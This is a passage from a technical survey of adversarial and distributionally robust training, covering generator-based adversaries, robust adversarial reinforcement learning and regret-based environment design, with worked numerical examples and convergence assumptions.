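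Substituting cross-entropy for classification error still allows a guarantee of robustness if the search is exact, although Robey and colleagues say it removes all guarantees. If the highest cross-entropy within the limit is below log 2, the correct class always has a probability above one half, so the network makes no mistake. But PGD does not reliably find the highest value, and with more than two classes, a cross-entropy above log 2 can occur with or without an error. With only two classes, as in the tumour network, the objection largely disappears, because the image with the highest cross-entropy is also the one closest to being misclassified, or the most strongly misclassified.

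Their alternative gives the players different objectives. For each wrong class, the adversary looks for the perturbation that most increases the network's score for that class relative to the correct one. It then picks the wrong class with the largest lead. A positive lead means a mistake, so if any perturbation within the limit causes one, an exact search finds it. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the chosen images. The game is no longer zero-sum, so the theory of saddle points does not apply, and the search is still nonconcave for a deep network. The search must also run once for every wrong class, which is nine times per image on CIFAR-10.

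The resulting algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), matched and sometimes outperformed leading attacks. Training with it gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training, but Robey and colleagues report that it avoided robust overfitting. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), still describes its robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive rather than better. Correcting the adversary's objective has therefore mainly changed how training behaves over time and has had little effect on the best robustness it reaches.

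Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, also change the adversary's objective. They replace the upper bound on the error with a lower bound, so raising the bound towards 1 forces the error up. This allowed them to prove that the PGD attack converges and to bound the number of training steps for networks of any width. The proof for the whole training process covers two-layer networks and data that a linear classifier can separate.

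## Adversaries that are trained generative models

A trained generator can produce new inputs from random numbers, or alter an image it was not trained on, in a single pass. An adversary that alters images by searching has to repeat the search for every new image. The developer of the tumour network could use the generator to make test patches with unfamiliar stains long after training ended.

However, using a generator makes the inner maximisation harder, because the expected loss is linear in the distribution but not in the weights that produce it. Suppose the generator in the stain game has a single weight ψ and makes a dark slide with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−ψ)) and a pale one otherwise. If the loss is higher by d on dark slides than on pale ones, the slope of the expected loss in ψ is q(1 − q)d.

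Suppose the generator has almost stopped making pale slides, with q = 0.999, and the learner adapts until its loss is 1 higher on pale slides than on the others. The generator could gain almost 1 by switching back, but the slope of its objective with respect to its weight is only about −0.001. The slope would be −1 for an adversary that adjusted q directly. The PL constant for this one-weight generator is therefore at most about 5 × 10⁻⁷. A deep generator can also have bad local maxima.

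### A density model as the second player

In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig use a neural model that assigns a probability P_ψ(x) to every example x, as a language model does for sentences. The adversary maximises

E_{P_ψ}[ℓ(θ; x)] − γ KL(P_ψ ‖ P)

where KL(A ‖ B) is the average of log(A/B) over data from A, and γ sets the price of departing from the training distribution P.

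Direct gradient ascent on this objective is awkward. A sentence is discrete, so no gradient can pass from the learner's loss through a generated sentence to the generator's weights. The standard way around this is the policy gradient, a formula from reinforcement learning:

∇ψ E_{P_ψ}[ℓ(θ; x)] = E_{P_ψ}[ℓ(θ; x) ∇ψ log P_ψ(x)]

The generator draws examples, and the update makes each one more likely in proportion to its loss. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the one-weight generator with q = 1/2 and losses of 1.0 for dark slides and 0.8 for pale ones, a dark sample gives an estimate of +0.5 and a pale one −0.4. The true slope is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so it takes an average over 81 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the slope. Subtracting the average loss of 0.9 first would give 0.05 for both samples. In larger problems,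 subtracting the average reduces the noise but does not eliminate it.

The KL term causes a second difficulty, because it needs the true probability of each example, which nobody knows.

Michel and colleagues reported that training the two players directly was unstable, and they replaced the game with a chain of approximations:

1. Fit the generator to the training data and keep a frozen copy, P₀, as a stand-in for P.
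2. Write down the adversary's best reply, Q*, whose density is proportional to P(x) exp(ℓ(θ; x)/γ). This is the KL adversary that reweights single examples.
3. Train the generator to imitate Q* by ordinary maximum likelihood on real examples, each weighted by exp(ℓ/γ). The weights need a normalising constant, which the algorithm estimates over a window of recent batches because a single batch is too noisy.
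4. Train the learner on real examples weighted by P_ψ(x)/P₀(x).

Step 3 minimises KL(Q* ‖ P_ψ), whereas the original objective amounts to minimising KL(P_ψ ‖ Q*). The two have the same solution if the generator can represent Q* exactly, but otherwise their solutions differ. For example, if the learner fails on two separate clusters of examples and the generator can only produce a single Gaussian, the original objective favours a Gaussian on one of the clusters, while the swapped one favours a wide Gaussian that covers both clusters and the empty space between them. The swap therefore discourages mode collapse but makes the adversary less concentrated on the examples where the learner fails.

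Neither player trains on generated examples in this scheme. This removes the noise of the policy gradient, but also the main attraction of a generator, since the learner sees only reweighted training examples. The generator does make the weights smoother, because a model of limited capacity tends to give similar sentences similar weights. A single mislabelled example therefore cannot easily dominate training.

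Because the adversary changes during training, it is also hard to choose which version of the learner to keep. The learner's loss may fall only because the adversary got weaker. Michel and colleagues therefore save adversaries from different points in the run and prefer the learner whose highest validation loss against them is lowest. They found the resulting models more robust than comparable baselines on toy data and language tasks, but they do not prove that the scheme converges.

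### A transport map trained alongside the game

The 2025 design by Cheng and colleagues can produce inputs outside the training data. Its adversary is a transport map, a function T that sends each image x to an altered image T(x), and it maximises

E_P[ℓ(θ; T(x)) − ‖T(x) − x‖²/(2λ)]

This is the Wasserstein-penalised game with the worst-case distribution written as the output of T. A map sends every copy of an image to the same output, so if all slides had the same stain, no map could turn half of them pale and half dark. The paper therefore assumes that P has a density, so no single image has positive probability. A theorem by Yann Brenier then shows that maps can do everything that general transport plans can.

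Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. For each training image xᵢ in the batch, move its altered copy vᵢ, which started at xᵢ, by one ascent step: vᵢ ← vᵢ + η[∇ᵥℓ(θ; vᵢ) − (vᵢ − xᵢ)/λ].
2. Take one descent step for the learner on the average loss at the altered copies.
3. Adjust the weights φ of a neural network T_φ to reduce the average of ‖T_φ(xᵢ) − vᵢ‖².

Only the third step involves a generator, T_φ, and the game uses nothing from it, since the learner trains only on the altered copies. How well T_φ is trained therefore affects neither the stability of the game nor the robustness of the learner. Its purpose is to alter new points without repeating the search. For example, with a fixed learner whose loss is v², and λ = 0.25, the altered copy of a point x converges to 2x. A network that has learned this rule maps an unseen point at 0.7 directly to 1.4.

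The main theorem covers the first two steps. It assumes that the loss is smooth and that, for every θ and every x, the adversary's objective has a single best destination v and satisfies the PL condition. GDA then takes at most order κ²ℓ/ε² steps to reach a θ where the gradient of Φ has norm at most ε. Here ℓ is now the smoothness constant of the penalised objective, and κ is ℓ divided by the PL constant. The step-size ratio is again of order κ².

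For large λ, the theorem assumes the PL condition instead of deriving it, and the example with loss v² and λ = 1 does not satisfy it. Below the limit of 1/2, the computation required still rises quickly as λ increases. With the same loss, κ is 3 at λ = 0.25 and 99 at λ = 0.49, so κ² rises from 9 to about 9,800.

Assuming that each image has a single best destination is also restrictive, because it implies that similar images move to similar places. The assumption fails for a patch that could become equally harmful by getting paler or darker, and the best map then jumps between the two changes across similar patches.

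The theorem does not cover the network. Cheng and colleagues state that their analysis uses no neural parametrisation, which lets them avoid approximation error and the nonconvex training of T_φ. They also leave out the effect of having finitely many training images. The theorem allows the learner's loss to be nonconvex, but it requires the change in the loss's gradient between any two settings of the weights to be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Even the two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² violates this condition, because its curvature grows without limit as the weights grow.

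The paper also analyses the reverse case, in which the learner is fast and the map is slow. This version requires the average loss to be strongly convex in θ for every map visited during the run. A variant with a proximal step for the map relaxes this requirement by counting curvature from the interaction between the learner and the map.

In the experiments, GDA converged on a two-dimensional regression problem with 200 points and λ = 0.5, bringing both gradients below 0.00001 in 751 steps. A method that solved the adversary's problem in an inner loop reached the same point but needed 1,078 gradient evaluations for the adversary. The learner-fast setting also converged on this problem.

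For images, the game was played in the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from them. This again avoids measuring changes by pixel distance. With 1,000 MNIST digits and 32 latent numbers, both players' gradients fell steadily after a short warm-up, and momentum made them fall faster. The players had equal step sizes, far from the theorem's ratio of κ². Cheng and colleagues suggest that making one player faster than the other may be mainly a proof technique.

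Training converged in these runs, and the learned map also produced plausible pictures for test digits. The main results are gradient norms and pictures rather than accuracy on a new distribution, so they don't show that the classifier became more robust. The map changes digits until the original classifier assigns them to another class, but keeps their labels. If a 4 has actually turned into a 9, the learner is training on a mislabelled digit, and a small gradient would not reveal the error.

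### A diffusion model held near the data

Wen and Yang put the generator itself into the game. Their method, GAS-DRO (DRO with a generative ambiguity set), uses a diffusion model or a VAE and defines the ambiguity set through the generator's own training loss:

min over θ of max over ψ of E_{P_ψ}[ℓ(θ; x)], subject to J(ψ) ≤ b

J(ψ) is the reconstruction loss on the training data. For a diffusion model, J measures how badly the network predicts the noise added to training examples. The generator's weights ψ can change in any way that raises the learner's loss, as long as J(ψ) does not exceed the budget b.

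The paper proves that KL(P ‖ P_ψ) is at most J(ψ) plus terms that do not depend on ψ. This divergence is infinite only if the generator omits something that the training data contain, so it allows new stains. Michel and colleagues instead penalise KL(P_ψ ‖ P), which rules out anything outside the training support.

The constraint on KL(P ‖ P_ψ) limits the share of the generator's output that can fall outside the training distribution, but not how strange those images can be. If 90% of the output follows the training distribution and 10% consists of images that never occur there, the divergence is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, whether the new images are slightly darker slides or pure static. Whether the new images stay consistent with the training data depends on what the network's architecture and initial training make easy to produce, although Wen and Yang present the constraint as a guarantee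 of that consistency.

### Enforcing the budget and training the generator

No simple formula returns a set of generator weights to the region where J(ψ) ≤ b. GAS-DRO therefore charges a price β for reconstruction loss and lets the generator maximise

E_{P_ψ}[ℓ(θ; x)] − βJ(ψ)

After each generator update, β increases if J(ψ) exceeds the budget and decreases if J(ψ) is below it. This is a dual update, a gradient step on β. For example, suppose the gain in loss is ψ, the reconstruction loss J(ψ) is ψ², and the budget is 0.25. The generator's best response is then ψ = 1/(2β), and β settles at 1, where ψ = 0.5 and the reconstruction loss equals the budget.

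The algorithm updates the generator with the policy gradient. The probability that a diffusion model produces a given image is hard to compute, because many sequences of denoising steps lead to the same image, but the probability of one sequence is easy to compute, since each step adds Gaussian noise of known size to the network's prediction. The algorithm therefore treats the sequence as a series of actions and the learner's loss at the end as the reward.

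To keep the updates steady, the experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO computes the ratio of each sequence's probability under the current generator to its probability under a reference, here the diffusion model as first trained on the data. Once this ratio reaches 1.4, the objective stops rewarding the generator for making the sequence more likely. Wen and Yang also adjust only the last 15 of the 500 denoising steps, which saves computation. Both choices constrain the adversary in practice, but neither is part of the ambiguity set in the theory.

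After updating the generator, the algorithm draws a new dataset from it and trains the learner on that dataset. In the two earlier designs, the learner does not train on the generator's output.

### What the GAS-DRO theorems assume

Under the first theorem, the generator's expected loss after K dual steps falls short of the worst case within the budget by at most a constant divided by √K. The average violation of the budget shrinks at the same rate. The stated conditions are a bound on J and a choice of step size. The proof in the appendix also assumes that every generator update finds the exact global maximum of the expected loss minus βJ(ψ).

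The theorem shows that the dual variable adjusts correctly if a separate procedure solves the nonconcave maximisation at every step. For a deep generator, that maximisation is the hard part of the problem, and a few epochs of PPO do not solve it.

Even when each maximisation is exact, the guarantee applies only to the average over the K generators. Suppose ψ lies between 0 and 1, the gain in loss and the reconstruction loss both equal ψ², and the limit on reconstruction loss is 0.25. The best allowed choice is ψ = 0.5. But each generator maximises (1 − β)ψ², where β is the dual variable, which gives ψ = 1 when β is below 1 and ψ = 0 when β is above 1. The dual updates lead to ψ = 1 for about a quarter of the generators. The average gain and average reconstruction loss are then both about 0.25, as the theorem guarantees, but every generator either has a reconstruction loss four times the limit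 or leaves the data unchanged.

The second theorem covers the learner. If the loss is bounded and smooth in θ, with a bounded slope, the average squared gradient of the smoothed Φ is at most

4sΔ + V₁/√n + V₂/√H

Here s is the smoothness constant, Δ is the adversary's error from the first theorem, n is the number of examples drawn from the generator in each round, H is the number of rounds, and V₁ and V₂ are constants. The loss need not be convex in θ, so the bound could apply to a smooth deep learner. According to the bound, halving the gradient takes 16 times as many dual steps, examples and rounds.

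This proof compares the loss on each generated distribution with the worst loss inside the budget. That comparison is valid only if the generator is inside the budget. The first theorem bounds only the average violation, so individual generators can be outside the budget, as one in four is in the example above. The second theorem therefore requires every generator to be inside the budget, as well as exact maxima.

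A generator can also be too weak to represent the shift that matters. Wen and Yang call a family of generators Γ-expressive if, for every distribution that might occur in use, some generator in the family comes within a Wasserstein distance of Γ. If the loss changes by at most Lₓ per unit of distance between inputs, limited expressiveness adds at most LₓΓ to the adversary's error, provided that the budget allows a generator that close. With Lₓ = 2 and Γ = 0.1, the adversary may fall short of the worst-case loss by up to 0.2. The developer of the tumour network cannot compute Γ without knowing which hospitals might use the network next.

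### How GAS-DRO performed

In the main test, a small recurrent network forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity (the emissions per unit generated) from data on recent hours. Wen and Yang trained it on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, and tested it on 14 sets of 312 sequences from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives the mean squared error and the training time on one graphics card.

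| Training method | Average error | Error on the worst test set | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 |
| Ordinary, with added diffusion-generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 |
| Reweighting under a KL limit | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 |
| Michel and colleagues' method | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 |
| GAS-DRO with a diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 |
| GAS-DRO with a VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 |

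GAS-DRO reduced the average error by 64% and did better than the 2021 method on every test set. Most of the reduction came from adding samples from an ordinary diffusion model, without an adversary. This accounts for 0.0179 of the total reduction of 0.0287, and the min-max part accounts for the remaining 0.0108. The 2021 method was only slightly better than this augmentation, even though it took about 14 times as long to train. Its small advantage is consistent with how it works, since its learner is never trained on generated examples.

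The results on generator size are mixed. Halving the width of the diffusion network raised the average error from 0.0163 to 0.0178 and the worst-case error from 0.0509 to 0.0608, as the analysis of expressiveness suggests. But the VAE, which needed about a quarter of the training time, had the lowest worst-case error.

The budget also affected the average error, which was lowest near b = 0.015. Below that, the generator stayed too close to the training data, and well above it, the learner guarded against irrelevant distributions. Wen and Yang chose the budget based on performance on validation datasets, but do not explain how these differ from the test sets. A developer with no data from the new distribution could not tune the budget this way. Wen and Yang also do not report how much the error varied between runs.

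A second test used 4,096 MNIST digits and a classifier with eight hidden units. Accuracy rose from 60.2% with ordinary training to 71.8% on USPS, the postal digits on which the invented domains of Volpi and colleagues had lowered accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered MNIST was almost unchanged, at 85.3% compared with 85.6%. Both experiments show that a generator can find useful shifts, but their learners are very small, so they provide little evidence about whether the game stays stable when the learner is a large network.

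### Comparing generators through their samples

Using a reconstruction loss requires having the generator's training data and being able to compute the generator's loss. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (GDRO) needs only samples from the original generator. Its learner also differs in that θ is a decision, such as how much stock to order. The algorithm solves a new game for each situation that requires a decision.

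The original generator, which stays frozen, predicts outcomes for the current situation, with distribution P₀. A second generator with weights ψ plays the adversary:

min over θ of max over ψ of E_{P_ψ}[ℓ(θ; y)], subject to S(P_ψ, P₀) ≤ r

S is the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the squared Wasserstein distance. It starts from

OT(A, B) = the minimum, over transport plans, of the average squared distance moved + τ KL(plan ‖ independent plan)

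where the independent plan ignores where each point came from. The second term spreads the plan out, which makes it fast to compute and gives it a smooth gradient. Because it also makes the cost of moving a distribution onto itself positive, the method subtracts that part:

S(A, B) = OT(A, B) − ½OT(A, A) − ½OT(B, B)

For two sets of M samples, S differs from the squared Wasserstein distance by at most τ log M. With τ = 0.01 and M = 100, this difference can reach 0.046, which is more than the squared distance of 0.04 between the two hospitals' stains in the transport example.

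This constraint, unlike the reconstruction budget, depends on how far new data lie from the old. If a tenth of the output moves a distance D away from everything else, the divergence rises by roughly D²/10, so turning that tenth into pure static uses up far more of the limit than slightly darkening the slides in it.

The update loop again penalizes the divergence with a Lagrange multiplier. For each value of the multiplier, the adversary takes several gradient steps. The gradients can pass directly through the generated samples, so the noisy policy gradient isn't needed. The multiplier then rises if the divergence is above r and falls if it is below. After K such rounds, the loop updates the decision using the average of its gradients against all K adversaries. Averaging suits the dual method, whose guarantees hold for the average of the K adversaries, not for the last one.

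### A convergence bound that does not reach zero

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a rate of 1/√K for the adversary's search, as does the corresponding result for GAS-DRO. Its theorem explicitly assumes exact maximisation, and an approximate search adds its average error to the bound.

Joint convergence of the decision and the adversary requires more. The loss must be convex in θ, the possible decisions must form a bounded convex set, and the loss may change by at most L per unit of distance between outcomes. The worst-case loss of the averaged decision then exceeds the best possible one by terms that shrink as the numbers of rounds grow, plus a remainder of

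2L√(r + τ log M)

The remainder appears because the adversaries in the run may violate the constraint, so the proof has to compare them with the allowed ones through the original generator. More training does not reduce the remainder. The paper attributes it to the method of proof and does not claim that the algorithm must have this error.

As it stands, the bound is too loose to show that the adversary helps, so the case for GDRO depends on its experiments. Let E = L√(r + τ log M). The paper also shows that no allowed generator can change the expected loss of any decision by more than E, compared with the original samples. The decision with the lowest expected loss on those samples, chosen without an adversary, therefore has a worst-case loss at most E above that lowest loss. Every other decision has at least as high a loss on the samples, so its worst-case loss is at most E below that lowest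 loss. The decision chosen without an adversary is therefore already within 2E of the optimum, which is all that the theorem guarantees in the limit.

The first experiment is a stock-ordering problem with 20 products. In a tenth of the simulated situations, demand occasionally jumps, and the original generator tends to underestimate these jumps. In those situations, GDRO reduced the excess cost over a decision-maker who knows the true distribution by 60%, from 22.6 to 9.0. The excess was 15.9 for GAS-DRO and 26.6 for reweighting under a KL limit. GDRO reduced the total cost by only 2.5%, from 537.1 to 523.5.

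On real retail data, GDRO had the lowest average cost, 1,203 compared with 1,230 for decisions based on the original generator. GAS-DRO, the best method in its own paper's tests, had the highest, 1,712, because it ordered about a third more stock than the original decisions. Its constraint averages the reconstruction loss over all training situations, so it may not control the generator well in a particular situation. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but it shows how much the result can depend on the constraint and its tuning.

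In the remaining experiment, a robot must cross a scene without hitting pedestrians. The adversary uses a frozen generator, SocialGAN, to predict the pedestrians' paths. The robot's planning problem is not convex, so the joint theorem does not apply. Over 200 tasks, collisions fell from 22 to 11, and the robot still reached its goal in 195 tasks. Reweighting the predicted paths gave 14 collisions, which is too close to 11 to distinguish the two methods with so few events. An adversary that could move the points of the paths freely did far worse, with 34 collisions and 142 arrivals, because it had no generator to keep the worst case realistic and so trained the robot to avoid movements that pedestrians do not make.

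### Deep learners and deep generators together

The available theorems all remove the generator's weights from the problem, either by letting the adversary move data points directly or by assuming that the best weights have already been found, so none of them describes gradient training of two deep networks against each other.

| Design | What it proves | Main assumptions | Does it cover a deep learner with a deep generator? |
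|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues: density model with a KL penalty | No convergence theorem | None stated for convergence | No |
| Cheng and colleagues: transport map with a Wasserstein penalty | GDA reaches a nearly stationary point of Φ in order κ²/ε² steps | Smooth loss; PL condition and a single worst case for every example | No, because the theorem leaves out the neural map; a smooth nonconvex learner is allowed |
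| Wen and Yang: diffusion model or VAE with a limit on reconstruction loss | The learner reaches a nearly stationary point of the smoothed Φ | Smooth, bounded loss; exact maximisation at every generator update; generators within the budget | Only if the generator's nonconcave problem is solved exactly each time |
| *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*: any sampler with a Sinkhorn limit | The averaged decision comes within a fixed remainder of the lowest worst-case loss | Loss convex in the decision; exact maximisation; bounded outputs and prices | No, because a deep learner's loss is not convex in its weights |

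## Trained opponents for agents and language models

A robot controller or a chatbot learns from the results of its own actions. An adversary sets the conditions in which the learner acts, such as the forces on the robot, the layout of a maze or the wording of a prompt. The learner is now a policy, a network that chooses each action from what it has observed. Its loss is the negative of its return, which is the total reward it collects in one attempt at the task.

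The adversary can't backpropagate this loss through the data, because a simulator or a sampled sentence comes between its choice and the outcome. Both players therefore use reinforcement learning, which relies on noisy estimates such as the policy gradient. Each player also changes the other's training data. A robot that falls over in the first second collects no data about the rest of the walk, so a strong adversary can deprive the learner of the experience it needs to improve.

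### Forces on a simulated robot

A controller trained in a simulator meets different friction and masses on a real robot. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treated such differences as extra forces. In their method, RARL, the adversary pushes on chosen points of the robot, such as a walker's feet, and its reward is minus the learner's. Training repeats two phases:

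1. Freeze the adversary and train the learner for a set number of rounds.
2. Freeze the learner and train the adversary for a set number of rounds.

Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trained 50 controllers with its method for each of five simulated tasks, each from different starting weights, and another 50 per task with ordinary reinforcement learning. Without any disturbance, the best RARL controller scored 7% higher than the best ordinary one on running and 8% higher on walking. It scored about 1% lower on swimming and hopping, and the same on balancing a pendulum. When the masses or friction in the test differed from those in training, the RARL controllers generally kept more of their reward.

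Pinto and colleagues report more stable training, meaning that the results depended less on the starting weights. They also warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the learner from doing the task. The limit on the adversary's force therefore plays the same role as the ambiguity set, and the developer has to choose it.

### When alternating updates destabilise the system

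Zhang, Hu and Başar tested the alternating scheme on a linear-quadratic system, a basic model in control theory, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the cost is quadratic in all three. The system is stable if the state returns to zero instead of growing. If the players make the system unstable during training, a real machine may break, and the cost is no longer well defined, so learning cannot continue.

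In their main example, the state is a single number x. The learner corrects it in proportion to its size, with gain θ, and the adversary disturbs it with gain ψ. With the sign of θ reversed from the paper's, the state after one step is

x′ = mx, where m = 2.7 − 0.45θ + 0.15ψ

The system is stable if m lies between −1 and 1. The learner pays for the size of the state and for its own effort, while the adversary pays for its effort at a price of 2.0736. From a starting state of 1, the total cost is

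(1 + θ² − 2.0736ψ²)/(1 − m²)

The saddle point is at about θ = 5.50 and ψ = 0.88. Suppose the learner starts at θ = 4.6, which gives a stable system when there is no disturbance, and the adversary then trains against it:

| Adversary's gain ψ | m | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 37 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 103 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |

As ψ approaches 2.47, m approaches 1 and the cost grows without limit. The adversary has no best response, and gradient ascent leads directly to instability. Zhang and colleagues observed this even with exact gradients and extremely small steps.

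Their robust stability condition excludes such starting points. In this example, it requires the adversary's penalty for any destabilising disturbance to exceed the learner's loss from it. The condition holds for θ between about 4.95 and 6.66, whereas without a disturbance the system is stable for θ between 3.78 and 8.22.

Training can fail even from a good starting point if each phase runs too long. At θ = 6.6 the condition holds, and the adversary's best reply is ψ = −2.56. If the learner then trains long enough against this frozen adversary, it lowers θ until the system becomes unstable. The adversary's effort is proportional to the state and reduces the objective, which the learner minimizes, so the learner gains by letting the state grow. At θ = 3 the objective is already about −54, and it falls without limit as θ approaches 2.92.

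Zhang and colleagues therefore let the adversary find its best reply before each small learner step. They proved that if the starting point meets the condition, every later controller does too, and the learner converges to the saddle point at a rate of 1/N over N steps. The proof is possible because all stationary points of the objective are saddle points, even though the objective is neither convex in the learner's gain nor concave in the adversary's. In simulations from such starting points, alternating single steps and even simultaneous GDA worked, but some schedules with several adversary steps failed.

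To find a good starting point, a developer can first train the controller alone to reduce its H∞ norm, the largest factor by which it amplifies a suitably weighted disturbance. The condition holds exactly when this norm is below 1, and at θ = 4.6 it is about 1.33. After this initial training, alternating single steps converged in the example where training had failed.

No such theorem covers a walking robot with a neural controller, but the imbalance between the players occurs there too. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller when a system is hard to stabilise. They add a stability constraint from control theory to training. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that such constraints need extra tuning and computation. Letting the adversary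 alter only the learner's actions also bounds its influence, but represents lasting changes in a robot's physics less well. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (2022) instead changes the adversary's objective, mixing two extreme scenarios so that the task stays hard but solvable.

### Choosing environments by regret

An adversary that controls the whole environment can easily make a task impossible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies how to generate environments that are useful for training. The developer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of the walls and the goal in a maze, and the adversary chooses one arrangement, called a level. If the adversary's reward is minus the learner's return, it does best by walling off the goal, and the learner learns nothing from that level.

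Regret removes this incentive. It is the best return that any policy could get on a level minus the learner's return. Here are three invented levels:

| Level | Best possible return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long winding path | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

An adversary that minimises the learner's return chooses the walled-off goal, and one that maximises regret chooses the winding path.

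The best possible return is usually unknown, so the algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The learner and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the learner's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist train to raise this estimate, and the learner trains to lower it.

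If agents get more reward for solving a level faster, PAIRED's estimated regret is highest on the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the learner can't. The levels therefore get harder as the learner improves. PAIRED can miss a solvable level that neither agent solves, because the estimated regret on that level is zero.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimising adversary and none for agents trained on random levels. On another, called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. These averages come from only five training runs per method, but they measure performance on environments unlike those in training.

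A test on a hopping robot showed the instability that Pinto and colleagues had warned about. The adversary's strength grew from a tenth of the robot's to equal it over 300 rounds. After that, the return-minimising adversary drove the learner's reward to zero for the rest of the run, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable.

Two theorems support the use of regret. If the players reach a Nash equilibrium, and the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response, the learner's worst-case regret is as low as possible. If success and failure also earn clearly different rewards, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level, the learner succeeds on every solvable level too. Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still states the guarantee on the condition that it does.

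### How learning stalls at minimax regret

A game can reach its equilibrium and still leave the learner with weaknesses that more training would remove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a game of 64 levers, one of which is correct. The adversary decides whether the learner can see which one is correct. The reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other, or 10 and −10 when the answer is hidden.

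When the answer is hidden, the learner can only guess. Its average return is about −9.7 and the best possible return is 10, so its regret is about 19.7, and no training can lower it. When the answer is visible, the regret is at most 2, and the learner could bring it to zero. The adversary keeps choosing hidden answers because their regret is higher, so the learner rarely practises with visible ones.

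This happened in the experiment, where a standard method that keeps a collection of high-regret levels was given exact regret values. The resulting policy was effectively random even when the answer was visible. Its worst-case regret was still as low as possible, so training had succeeded by the game's measure.

The remedy, ReMiDi, trains the learner through a series of games. Once the first game converges, ReMiDi fixes the learner's behaviour in every situation that could arise on the levels the adversary was using. A new adversary then chooses among the remaining levels, and the learner trains only in situations that could not arise on the earlier ones. Beukman and colleagues proved that, if each game reaches its equilibrium, the original guarantee still holds and the worst regret on the remaining levels never increases.

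ReMiDi solved every lever game with a visible answer. On four simulated robots, where the adversary could choose between a walking task and a guessing task, its average walking reward ranged from 193 to 344, compared with −50 to 126 for the standard method. Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain a lot of regret that no policy can remove, and they acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In practice, they run each game for a fixed time and assume that it has roughly converged.

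### A convergence guarantee for a finite set of levels

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, object to how Dennis and colleagues use the minimax theorem. The proof lets the learner choose probabilities over a finite list of policies, which makes the game convex-concave. In practice, the learner and the level generator are both neural networks, and the game is neither convex nor concave in their weights.

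Monette and colleagues replace the generator with a probability yᵢ for each of N fixed levels. If sᵢ(θ) is the learner's regret on level i, the adversary maximises

Σ yᵢ sᵢ(θ) − α Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

The last term, with its minus sign, is α times the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Apart from a constant, it is the same KL penalty that keeps group DRO's weights from collapsing onto one group. It makes the objective strongly concave in y, so the theory for nonconvex learners with strongly concave adversaries applies. The theorem needs these assumptions:

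- The number of levels and the length of each attempt are finite, and the rewards are bounded.
- The policy is a smooth function of its weights and gives every action at least some small probability.
- The adversary gives every level at least a probability ξ.
- The score is one for which the game is zero-sum, such as regret or minus the return.

Two-time-scale GDA then finds, in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε⁴, a policy at which the gradient of the worst-case loss Φ, which includes the entropy term, has norm below ε. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the run, not the last one.

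The theorem requires the adversary's step size to exceed the learner's by a factor of order κ², as in the general theory. Here κ is at least N. Because the probabilities sum to 1, ξ is at most 1/N, so the maximum curvature of the entropy term, α/ξ, is at least αN. Dividing by the strong concavity constant α gives N. With 1,000 levels, the step sizes would have to differ by a factor of about a million.

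The experiments depart from these assumptions because following them gave worse results. They use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm instead of the theorem's simple gradient step, and most keep replacing low-scoring levels with new ones. Some versions also replace regret with learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the learner solves a level. Learnability is highest at p = 1/2 and zero for levels that the learner always or never solves. With learnability as the score, the game is no longer zero-sum and the convergence theorem does not apply.

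On Minigrid, a set of mazes where regret can be computed exactly, the version that used regret as its score did by far the best on the hardest solvable levels. On XLand-Minigrid, a harder benchmark, the method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability as its score. On Craftax, a complex survival game, it did about as well as a simpler method that used the same score. The choice of score therefore mattered at least as much as the convergent game in two of the three tests.

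### Attackers and defenders made from language models

Language models can also write levels, and *COvolve* (2026) has them generate both the environments and the policies in a zero-sum game. Safety training is a more common use of trained opponents. Developers usually collect prompts that make a model respond harmfully, then fine-tune the model to respond to them safely, but attackers may have changed their methods by then. Several recent methods instead train the attacker and the defender together.

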